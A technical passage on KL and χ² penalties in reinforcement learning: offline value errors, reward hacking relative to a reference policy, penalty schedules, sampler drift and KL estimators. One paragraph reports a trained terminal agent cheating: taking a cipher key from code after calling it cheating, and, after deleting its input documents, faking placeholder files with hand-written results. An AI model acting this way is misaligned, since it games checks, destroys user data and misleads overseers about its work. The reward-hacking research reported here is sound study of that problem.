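The planner helps as a prior because its simulations add information that the policy network does not yet have, whereas the default policy used by Galashov and colleagues helps because it has less information than the policy. Copying the planner is useful up to a point. It is a prior only in a loose sense, because it has already favoured actions with high estimated returns and the policy update then favours them again. Strict Bayesian updating would not count the same evidence twice, but here the prior is a means of finding better actions, and the double counting does no harm as long as the estimates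 are sound.

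## Closeness as protection against a wrong reward

Designers can also use closeness to keep a policy where its reward and value estimates are reliable. These estimates come from data and are often accurate only for behaviour that resembles the data. Ziegler and colleagues gave this as one of the reasons for their penalty. A designer can have this reason without liking the reference policy's behaviour or treating it as a prior, but would no longer need closeness for this purpose if the reward and value estimates were perfect.

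### Value errors in offline learning

In offline learning, a policy can go wrong even when every recorded reward is correct. The dataset contains rewards for actions that somebody took, but the learner also has to estimate the long-term value of actions that nobody took. Q-learning, a standard method, trains its estimates towards the target

y = r + γ · max Q(s′,a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over every action a′ available there. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why the maximum is dangerous offline. It can pick an action that the dataset never contains in s′. If Q overestimates that action, the error passes into the value of the preceding state, and from there into earlier ones.

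Overestimation can occur even when the errors average zero. Suppose ten unrecorded actions are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimated values have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.5 on average, and with γ = 0.99 almost all of it passes back to the previous state. According to *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021), the overestimate can also grow, because neural networks are smooth. Raising one estimate tends to raise those of similar actions, which can push the original estimate up again. An agent that could act would correct the estimate by trying the overrated action and getting a poor result, but an offline learner can't try it.

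Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the problem extrapolation error and measured it on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained an offline agent with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, on three fixed sources of data. The first came from a million steps with a lot of random noise, the second from another DDPG agent as it learned, and the third from an expert. In all three cases, the offline agent did much worse than the agent that collected the data. In the second case, the gap appeared in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and the same data. With expert data, the offline agent soon came to favor actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

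The actions that maximise the learned Q can lie far from the data. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) compared the size of these actions with that of the recorded ones. Recorded actions averaged 60–80% of the largest possible size, whereas the maximising actions were almost always at the edge of the allowed range.

One remedy is a support constraint, which lets the policy take any action that appears in the data, but no others. Fujimoto and colleagues propose BCQ, which trains a generative model to suggest actions like those recorded in similar states. A second network adjusts the suggestions slightly, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. They also prove that, in problems with finitely many states and no randomness, Q-learning restricted to recorded actions does at least as well as the behaviour in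 the data, starting from any recorded state.

Another remedy is a behaviour penalty. *Adaptive Behavior Cloning Regularization for Stable Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes TD3+BC, which adds a cloning loss to the policy's objective. CRR and AWAC get a similar effect by weighting the cloned actions. Other methods instead lower the value estimates for unsupported actions. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) still divides the field into these two approaches.

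A support constraint and a penalty treat rare actions differently. If the recorded behaviour takes an excellent action 1% of the time, a policy that always takes it satisfies a support constraint but has a reverse KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The penalty therefore discourages actions with few examples, whose values are less certain, more than the constraint does. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization* (2021) objects that the penalty can be too restrictive, holding the policy back even where Q is accurate, and argues that its strength should depend on the state.

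### Reward models outside their training data

When the reward comes from a learned model, the reward itself contains errors. The model's score is a proxy reward, which training optimises in place of the true reward that the designers care about. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the problem to reward models that learn incidental features of preferred answers, such as length. These features may predict human choices well on the training texts, but a policy can produce answers that show them to a far greater degree than any training text did.

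Miao and colleagues trained a reward model that compresses each answer into a representation meant to keep only what predicts human preference. They compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning, using GPT-4 to identify those that exploited the reward model. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the representations of exploitative answers lay far outside the region occupied by the original model's answers, while those of normal answers stayed within it.

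They therefore penalise an answer's distance from that cloud, measured relative to the cloud's spread in each direction, instead of the change in the answer's token probabilities. A policy can then reword an answer freely as long as the answer's representation stays typical. They prove that the penalty is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in the space of representations. However, the penalty depends on the reward model's compressed representation, so it cannot separate two answers that differ only in ways the compression discards.

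More experience can correct an agent's wrong value estimate but not a wrong reward, because the agent observes only the proxy reward when it tries a new action.

### Defining reward hacking by a reference policy

Reward hacking happens when a policy does well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one. This is hard to define precisely. Training on the negative of the true reward also lowers the true reward, but nobody would call the negative a proxy. And a policy that optimises a reasonable proxy with mediocre results may not have hacked it. An earlier definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022) counted a proxy as unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

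*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines both proxy rewards and reward hacking relative to the reference policy. A reward function is a proxy with correlation r > 0 if it has that correlation with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

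In their traffic example, a few self-driving cars travel among human drivers where a ramp joins a motorway. The true reward is short journey times, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speed comes with shorter journeys. But a policy trained only on average speed parks a car on the ramp, so that motorway traffic flows freely while the cars behind it wait forever. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the proxy's failure doesn't show up in their driving.

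The definition also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's answers is at most 20% of the variance in true reward, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8. The learned and true rewards can still differ by any amount on answers the reference policy never gives.

### A lower bound on true reward

From the correlation alone, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a guarantee. Measure the gain in each reward relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. When an episode is a single answer, the guarantee is

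true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √( (1−r²) · χ²(π‖π_ref) ) ]

χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[ π(y)/π_ref(y) − 1 ], averaged over the trained policy's answers

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence, another measure of distance between policies, limits how much of a gain in proxy reward can come from error in the proxy. Both rewards are first rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The error is then defined as the proxy minus r times the true reward, where r is the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy. Under that policy, the error has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can shift the error's mean by at most this standard deviation, √(1 − r²), times √χ². Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from true reward.

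Maximising the guarantee means maximising

E[proxy reward] − λ · √χ²(π‖π_ref), with λ = σ · √(1−r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the reference policy. The required penalty grows as the correlation falls, but most of the growth comes early. It is zero for a perfect proxy, 0.44σ at r = 0.9, 0.87σ at r = 0.5 and almost σ at r = 0.1. A proxy has to be very good before the designer can relax much. The factor 1/r does not make weak proxies attractive, because the guaranteed gain can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1−r²))/r, which is 0.63 at r = 0.9 and only 0.05 at r = 0.1.

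The reference policy has a guaranteed gain of zero, so the exact maximum is at least zero and the policy that attains it never hacks the reward. But that policy may not improve on the reference. For every r, Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain.

### χ² compared with KL

In the running example, let the earlier rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for answers A, B and C be the proxy, and let the true rewards be 0, 1 and −0.4. The proxy is badly wrong about C, but the reference policy gives C only 5% of the time, so the correlation is still 0.50. The last two columns give the change in true reward from the reference, in standard deviations:

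| | A, B, C | Proxy reward | True reward | χ² | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.40, 0.39, 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.73 | +0.14 | +0.16 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.004, 0.084, 0.912 | 1.91 | −0.28 | 15.7 | −1.41 | −1.13 |
| χ² penalty, λ = 0.87σ | 0, 0.69, 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.57 | 2.8 | +0.44 | +0.74 |
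| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | −0.40 | 19 | −1.78 | −1.39 |

With β = 0.25, the KL penalty permits reward hacking. No value of β gives a true reward above 0.31 with the KL penalty, whereas the χ² penalty gives 0.57 at the strength the formula prescribes.

The reason is how each divergence treats answers that become much more common. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π/π_ref, while χ² averages the ratio minus one. At β = 0.25, C is 18 times as likely as under the reference policy, which counts as 2.9 in the KL average and 17 in the χ² average. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that because the logarithm grows slowly, a policy under a KL penalty can drift into nonsensical text. The difference matters even more when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few answers score far higher than they deserve.

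The example favours χ² because these true rewards are the worst possible given a correlation of 0.5. If C really were the best answer, giving it only 31% of the time would lose much of the available reward.

### Where small changes lead

In longer episodes, the guarantee needs the χ² divergence between occupancy measures instead of action probabilities. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

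μ_π(s,a) = (1−γ) · E[ number of visits to (s,a), each weighted by γᵗ ]

where t is the time step of the visit. Two policies can have nearly the same action probabilities and very different occupancy measures, because small differences accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy. The patient's glucose nevertheless drifted far outside the healthy range.

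A simplified version of one of their proofs shows how this happens. An agent stays in a good state until it takes one particular action, which moves it permanently to a bad state. The reference policy takes that action 1% of the time and the new policy 2% of the time, a divergence of 0.004 nats at each step in the good state. With γ = 0.99, the share of time in the good state falls from 50% to 34%. If γ is instead 0.999 and the two probabilities are 0.1% and 0.2%, the divergence per step is a tenth as large, but the share of time in the good state falls just as far.

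If the proxy ranks these two states in the wrong order but is right elsewhere, it can still correlate with the true reward. The agent then earns the false reward at every step after it leaves, but is penalized only for the choice to leave. A larger β would prevent this, but the β required grows with the length of the episode. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no fixed penalty on average divergence between action probabilities, such as KL or χ², prevents this in every problem.

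For chatbots, the two kinds of divergence are equal if a whole answer counts as one action. For KL, they are also equal up to a constant factor when each token counts as an action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial text. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two to differ when models use tools or hold long conversations. For KL, they stay equal if the state includes the entire transcript, because the probabilities of the tools' and users' replies cancel out of the ratio. They differ if the designer cares about a state that many transcripts can lead to, such as the contents of a database.

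### Five tests of the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in an algorithm called Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Occupancy ratios cannot be computed directly in large problems, so ORPO trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio, and ORPO subtracts a penalty based on this estimate from the proxy reward.

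The five environments pair a plausible reference policy with a proxy that training can hack:

- In the traffic task, the reference imitates a standard model of human driving.
- In the pandemic task, the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits the political cost. The reference imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and ones that governments used.
- In the glucose task, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. The reference imitates a conventional insulin controller.
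- In the chatbot task, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered. The reference is a trained policy that acts at random 10% of the time.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the best penalty strength for each method:

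| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, action probabilities | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ², action probabilities | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
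| χ², occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, training led to hacking of the proxy reward in every environment. Penalties on action probabilities prevented the collapse but brought almost no improvement over the reference in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Occupancy penalties improved on the reference in all four tasks where they differ from action penalties. Switching between χ² and KL usually changed the results less than switching between occupancy and action probabilities, except in the tomato task. A variant of the occupancy penalty that counts only states did better still in the pandemic task, but its χ² version barely beat the reference in the traffic task.

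For chatbots, the main advantage of χ² was that its penalty strength was easier to set. Models trained with χ² beat the reference at strengths from 0.0008 to 0.08, a hundredfold range, while those trained with KL beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08. Even at KL's best strength, one of the five runs ended in reward hacking, and a GPT-4o-mini judge preferred that model's answers to the reference's only 12% of the time. The χ² runs all won 52–54% of comparisons.

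These results are hard to apply in practice because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward. The theory's formula could in principle set the strength instead, but it did not match the best values well. For χ² penalties on state–action occupancy, the best λ was 0.2σ in three tasks and 0.02σ in the pandemic task. The formula recommends 0.2σ only when the proxy's correlation with the true reward is about 0.98, so a designer who followed it with a weaker proxy would have used a stronger penalty than the one that worked best.

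### Optimising for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, replace the lower bound with the exact worst case. They consider every reward function that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the policy that does best under the least favourable one. The search over reward functions has a closed solution, which leaves the objective

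r · (proxy gain) − √(1−r²) · √( χ² − (proxy gain)² )

Unlike the earlier objective, this one does not penalize the movement away from the reference that is needed to raise the proxy, because it subtracts the squared gain. Its penalty is also stronger relative to the reward, by a factor of 1/r, which matters most for weak proxies. In the running example, the new formula gives exactly the actual changes in the table, because those true rewards are the worst case. The policy that maximizes it answers B 71% of the time and C 29%, and raises the true reward from 0.57 to 0.60.

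Liu and colleagues also found a practical fault in ORPO. Its discriminator got too few updates to estimate the ratios well, so trained policies still visited states and actions that the reference policy never visited. More discriminator training halved the time spent there in the traffic task, and their own method, Max-Min, eliminated it. In the next table, the reference policy scores 0 in every cell, and the worst case excludes behaviour that the reference never shows:

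| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ORPO, true reward | 16.9 | −1.0 | 6,000 | 8.3 | 6.3 |
| Max-Min, true reward | 12.7 | 1.3 | 6,300 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| ORPO, worst case | −19,600 | −5.3 million | −27.5 | −1.84 | −1.51 |
| Max-Min, worst case | −268 | −63 | −1.7 | −0.10 | −1.37 |

Max-Min has a much better worst case in most tasks, but it gets less true reward in three of the five. ORPO did worse than the reference policy in the pandemic task, although it had outperformed it in the original experiments.

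A more serious problem is that all the worst cases are negative. A policy that copied the reference would score zero, so by the measure that Max-Min optimises, each trained policy is worse than no training. This could not happen at the objective's exact optimum, but training did not reach that optimum. The policies mostly did well because the true rewards in these tasks were far more favourable than the worst case.

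A narrower set of possible rewards gives more useful guarantees. In a second version, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. Training against the worst weights gave worst-case values of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task. These fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when they computed the worst case with the true reward's features, including the political cost that the pandemic proxy omits. Designers can also use the worst weights to see which features a policy could exploit.

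### A known correlation and a good reference

Both guarantees require r, which nobody knows in advance, and Max-Min was sensitive to it. Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. Max-Min beat the reference on true reward only at 0.3 and 0.4 in the traffic task, and only at 0.7 and above in the pandemic and glucose tasks. At r = 0.1, the glucose policy scored −169,300, against −79,700 for the reference. This is another sign that training fell short of the optimum, because choosing a low r means assuming a poor proxy, which pulls the optimum towards the reference and should be safe.

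They suggest estimating r by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour, then using the lower end of the confidence interval. With 100 independent samples and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. The sample cannot test behaviour the reference policy never shows, and the guarantees cover only policies that avoid such behaviour entirely.

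The guarantees are also relative to the reference. A policy with a positive guarantee is close to the best possible if the reference is, but if the reference is poor, a policy can avoid reward hacking by this definition and still be poor. In the experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, training with the χ² occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks. It achieved 11% in the pandemic task, where the reference was much further from what training on the true reward could reach.

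## Closeness as a temporary aid to training

Some designers want the policy to stay close to the reference only while it is still learning. Early in training, the policy seldom earns reward and its updates are noisy. A pull towards a competent model keeps its answers coherent and varied enough for it to find good ones. Once it finds them reliably, the pull mostly limits further improvement. In kickstarting, a teacher plays a similar role, and designers often lower the weight on imitating it as training goes on.

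On this view, a policy trained with a penalty that is later removed should end up better than one trained without a penalty, and at least as good as one that kept the penalty to the end. The reference can still affect the result after β reaches zero. If rewards are 0 or 1, every policy that always answers correctly is then optimal, whether it uses one method or ten. Earlier updates influence which of these policies training reaches, so a penalty applied only in the first hundred steps can change the final policy.

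### When a program checks the answer

Some developers go further and use no penalty at all. In mathematics and programming, software can compare the model's final answer with a known one, or run tests on its code. Lambert argues that rewards based on such checks are much less prone to over-optimisation than learned reward models, so there is less error for the penalty to guard against. The penalty still slows learning, so developers of reasoning models have often dropped it.

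Even a small β can produce a large penalty when answers are long. At β = 0.005, a divergence of 200 nats cancels a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A model that differs from the reference by 0.01 nats per token accumulates 80 nats over an answer of 8,000 tokens, which gives a penalty of 0.4.

The argument depends on the quality of the checks. Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TMAX*, trained small models to carry out tasks by typing commands into a terminal. They had another language model review their automatically generated tasks, and it flagged 76.4% for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for giving away the answer. They repaired the faulty tasks before training.

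The trained model still cheated occasionally. In one test it had to recover a cipher's key by cryptanalysis, but imported it from the cipher's code after calling this cheating in its reasoning. In another it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. Ivison and colleagues did not test whether a KL penalty would have made such behaviour rarer.

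### Recipes without the penalty

According to Lambert, the developers of GLM-5 removed the penalty to speed up improvement, and the recipe for Kimi K3 has no reference policy at all. Training without a reference policy also avoids running a second model to score every sampled token. Lambert also shows a run without a penalty on OLMo 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Developers can measure the divergence without penalising it, and a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

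Ivison and colleagues tried a small penalty because their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. It made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and their final recipe sets the penalty weight, β, to zero. They report this result in one sentence, without giving the weight they tried or the amount of reward lost, so it is unclear whether a smaller weight, or one that fell during training, would have limited the collapses with less loss of reward. Their best model with 9 billion parameters scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of terminal skills, compared with 21% before training, so large gains are possible without a penalty.

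### Lowering the penalty during training

The clearest evidence for a temporary penalty comes from Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *RETOOLSQL*. Their system turns questions into database queries, and can run a draft query and inspect the result before it answers. Most of the reward depends on whether the final query returns the right rows. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 model twice, once without a penalty and once with this schedule:

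- β = 0.005 for the first 40 steps
- β = 0.001 for the next 40 steps
- β = 0 from step 80 onward

Without a penalty, the policy's entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps and accuracy stalled. Entropy matters because GRPO, the training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If all the answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, and the model kept improving after step 100.

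The model trained with the schedule was about two percentage points more accurate, a difference of 32 of the 1,534 test questions. Each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.2 points, so the difference could be partly chance. Kakkar and colleagues also used the schedule on the 31-billion-parameter version, and it again gave the best results. That model's entropy started at only 0.17, so there was less entropy to preserve.

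This comparison tests only half of the prediction, because it includes no run with a constant penalty. It also doesn't show why the penalty helped. Reverse KL contains an entropy bonus as well as a pull towards the reference, so a plain entropy bonus might have worked equally well.

Other recipes keep β fixed but periodically replace the reference policy. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, do this so that the policy can move well away from its starting point. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, point to ProRL, a recipe for long training runs that also resets its reference. They cite it as evidence that the penalty can prevent overfitting and keep long runs stable without limiting performance.

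Resetting the reference has much the same effect as lowering β. If training reaches the exact optimum before each reset, every period multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), just as repeated trust-region updates do. After n periods, the policy is the optimum for the original reference with a penalty weight of β/n. These recipes keep a penalty in the objective throughout, but they let the policy move gradually further from the original model.

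### Relaxing the penalty at decisive tokens

A designer can also relax the penalty at particular tokens. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* does this by weighting the penalty by the pretrained model's certainty. It developed the idea from a study of how a small model learns to add longer numbers, writing out its working one digit at a time. A model trained only on three-digit numbers tends to go wrong on 1381 + 1328 at the point where it has to handle the extra digit, because it treats the number as if it were shorter.

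The paper calls such places critical tokens. A token is critical if a mistake there almost always makes the final answer wrong and the pretrained model is much less certain there than elsewhere. On a scale from 0 to 1, certainty at critical tokens was 0.33 below average for a model pretrained on numbers of up to three digits, and 0.13 below for one pretrained on numbers of up to seven digits.

The weight on the penalty at each token is

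( 1 − entropy / maximum entropy )^k

where the entropy is that of the pretrained model's next-token probabilities and k controls how sharply the penalty falls with uncertainty. Suppose there are 20 possible characters. Where the pretrained model is certain of the next one, the weight is 1. Where it is split evenly between two, the weight is 0.77 with k = 1 and 0.07 with k = 10. With a large k, the model can change its mind at the uncertain step at little cost and still pays the full price for changing the format of its working.

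In the main comparison, a model pretrained on numbers of up to seven digits learned to add eight-digit numbers. Its probability of making the right choice at critical tokens rose and stayed high with the weighted penalty, but often fell back to its starting level with the ordinary penalty. This drop is consistent with the ordinary penalty undoing what the model had learned.

The method helps only if the pretrained model has low confidence in its mistakes, because the full penalty still applies when the model is confidently wrong, a limitation noted in the paper. The main comparison used the ordinary penalty as its baseline, so it does not show that a selective penalty is better than no penalty. The model had 85 million parameters and performed only addition, a task in which the decisive steps are unusually easy to identify.

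### Drift from the sampler

Developers who drop the reference policy still need to control how the policy changes. Training systems for language models usually pair an inference engine, which generates answers quickly, with a trainer, which computes the updates. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that small numerical differences can make the two give different token probabilities even with identical weights.

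Asynchronous training widens the gap between the policy being updated, π, and the sampler, μ, which is the policy that generated the tokens. The inference engine keeps generating while the trainer updates the model, so an answer may come from weights that are several updates old. The trainer corrects for this by multiplying each token's contribution by π/μ, but the correction becomes unreliable when π and μ are far apart.

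Qi and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. They measure the difference between π and μ by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their token probabilities. For an answer of T tokens,

true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 2 · R · T · (T−1) · D²

where R is the largest possible reward and D is the largest total variation at any point in the text. With R = 1, keeping the error term below 0.1 requires D to be below 0.0022 for answers of 100 tokens, and below 0.000022 for answers of 10,000. An answer that is a hundred times longer therefore tolerates only a hundredth of the drift per token.

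This agrees with the experience of Ivison and colleagues, whose training became less stable when tasks took more than ten turns but showed no such instability in pilot runs with fewer than five. Lambert, a co-author, concludes that in long tasks with tools, drift from the sampler has become a more pressing problem than drift from the initial model.

The usual safeguard is the clipping rule in PPO, which GRPO also uses. It stops pushing a token's probability further once the ratio π/μ leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Qi and colleagues object that the ratio is a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. They propose DPPO, or Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization, which uses an estimate of the divergence instead. In its simplest version, the estimate is the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. If the change exceeds a limit, DPPO ignores any update that would increase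 it. The table applies both rules to an example from their paper, with the limit of 0.1 that Ivison and colleagues used:

| | Rare token becomes likelier | Common token becomes less likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability under the sampler | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| Probability under the updated policy | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| PPO, range 0.8 to 1.2 | blocks further change | allows further change |
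| Change in probability | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| DPPO, limit 0.1 | allows further change | blocks further change |

PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, so it can block a change that moves 1% of the probability while allowing one that moves 19%. Restricting changes to rare tokens slows learning, because the tokens that open up new lines of reasoning often start out rare. The ratio is also especially sensitive to numerical mismatch for rare tokens, whereas total variation stays stable.

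In a test on competition mathematics, a 30-billion-parameter model learned faster and more stably with DPPO than with GRPO. Ivison and colleagues also found that DPPO limited collapse in their terminal tasks, although they needed other measures too, such as higher numerical precision in the model's output layer and larger groups of answers. According to Lambert, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use related rules that discard the updates for tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the trainer and the sampler.

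The theorem explains why long answers need tight control, but it doesn't guarantee that these recipes are safe. With D = 0.1 and R = 1, the error term exceeds 1 even for an eight-token answer. Checking only the sampled token can also miss changes among the other tokens, since one token's probability never changes by more than the total variation and can change by much less.

Like any trust region, a limit on drift from the sampler does not keep the policy near its starting point. But a penalty for moving away from the original model can help stabilise training when the policy has drifted from the sampler. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) trained two models on answers that could come from weights up to ten updates old. Training was unstable without a penalty, and a penalty weight of 0.005 stabilised it with either of two suitable implementations. These runs used a variant of GRPO, so they don't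 show whether the penalty would help alongside DPPO.

### Three estimates of the same divergence

Two projects can report the same β and still apply different penalties. A language model has far too many possible answers for a program to compute the KL divergence exactly, so training software estimates it from sampled answers. Let ρ be the reference policy's probability for a sampled answer divided by the trained policy's. The three common estimates are:

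k1 = −log ρ

k2 = ½ · (log ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − log ρ

The average of k1 over the trained policy's answers is exactly the reverse KL divergence, but single values vary a lot and can be negative. k3 has the same average because ρ − 1 averages zero. k3 is never negative, and it varies less than k1 when the two policies are similar. k2 is also never negative, but its average only approximates the divergence.

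The software can use an estimate in two ways. It can subtract β times the estimate from the reward and treat the result as a fixed number, or it can add β times the estimate to the loss and differentiate the formula. PPO typically puts k1 in the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for each answer and how often each answer occurs, so the full gradient has two parts:

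∇E[k] = E[ k · ∇log π(y) ] + E[ ∇k ]

An estimate in the reward supplies only E[k · ∇log π(y)], and an estimate in the loss supplies only E[∇k].

Suppose a model can answer only yes or no. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and the trained policy answers yes 90% of the time. Their KL divergence is 0.368 nats. The policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of answering yes. A correct penalty lowers it with a force of 0.198 for each unit of β. In the table, positive forces pull the policy back towards the reference and negative ones push it further away:

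| | Average estimate (nats) | Force, estimate in reward | Force, estimate in loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| k1 | 0.368 | 0.198 | 0 |
| k2 | 0.285 | −0.101 | 0.198 |
| k3 | 0.368 | −0.202 | 0.400 |

Only k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss give the correct gradient. Liu and colleagues prove that these two are equivalent when the samples come from the current policy. k2 works in the loss even though it is the only one of the three estimators whose average differs from the true divergence, so a good estimate of the divergence does not necessarily give a good gradient.

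Differentiating k1 in the loss removes the reference policy and leaves only ∇log π(y). The average of this gradient is always zero because probabilities sum to one, so the term adds noise to each update but doesn't move the policy in any consistent direction.

Putting k2 or k3 in the reward pushes the policy in the wrong direction in this example. The trained policy gives the answer "no" too rarely, so a correct penalty should encourage that answer. k1 does this because its value for "no" is −1.61, which becomes a bonus when the software subtracts it. k3 penalizes "no" by 2.39 and "yes" by only 0.14, which makes "no" even rarer.

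The force of 0.400 from k3 in the loss equals the gradient of the forward KL divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* points out that GRPO's usual penalty therefore minimises forward KL at each token when the samples come from the current policy, although its users generally describe it as reverse KL. With this penalty, the exact optimum of the objective is not the tilted policy.

Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that k3 in the loss restrained the policy less than k2 did. The example suggests why, since nine-tenths of k3's average force comes from the one answer in ten that is "no". In a real vocabulary, the tokens that supply most of the force may be so rare that a batch contains none of them. The remaining force is weak because it levels off for tokens that the policy has made much more likely. If a token is 100 times as likely as under the reference, the correct coefficient is 4.6, but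 k3's is 0.99. If it is 100 times less likely, the correct coefficient is −4.6 and k3's is −99, so such a token can cause a very large update when it does appear.

The equivalence between k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss holds when a whole answer counts as one action. If the software instead computes k2 for each token and sums the results, the gradient leaves out how an early token affects the divergence of later ones. Putting k1 in the reward includes this effect if each token's update uses the penalties on the tokens that follow it.

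### Samples from an older policy

Zhang and colleagues found another error in GRPO's penalty. When the samples come from an older policy, each one needs a weight equal to its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the older one. GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the KL term.

Suppose the yes-or-no samples come from an older policy that answered yes 80% of the time. Without importance weights, the average of k3 is 0.59 nats instead of 0.37, and its gradient is 0.76, almost four times the correct value of 0.198. If the software includes the weight and differentiates the whole product, the gradient is correct. The weight depends on the current policy, so differentiating it supplies the missing part of the gradient.

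Zhang and colleagues combined the corrected penalty with periodic updates of the reference and a new clipping rule. Their method scored up to six percentage points higher on competition mathematics than DAPO, a variant of GRPO whose developers recommended dropping the penalty. Because the method changes several things at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the corrected penalty. *A Comedy of Estimators* notes that the correction is exact for the divergence at each token but not for the divergence of whole answers.

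### The estimators in training runs

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested k1 and k3, each in the reward and in the loss, on mathematics problems, using fresh samples and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The results mostly match what the gradients predict. Putting k3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty weight from 0.05 to 1. Putting k1 in the loss made training unstable at some weights, and where training was stable, it performed like training without a penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

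Liu and colleagues also tested k1 in the loss, on a model with 1.5 billion parameters at β = 0.5, and could hardly distinguish the run from one without a penalty. The two results are compatible, since noise that averages to zero may be harmless in one run and disruptive in another. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, the unstable training collapsed at every weight tested when each batch was used for four updates instead of one.

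Putting k1 in the reward gave better models than putting k3 in the loss, the other stable combination. At β = 0.05, Qwen2.5-7B scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. Putting the estimate in both the reward and the loss also beat k3 in the loss alone. In the example, the two forces for k3 add up to the correct 0.198.

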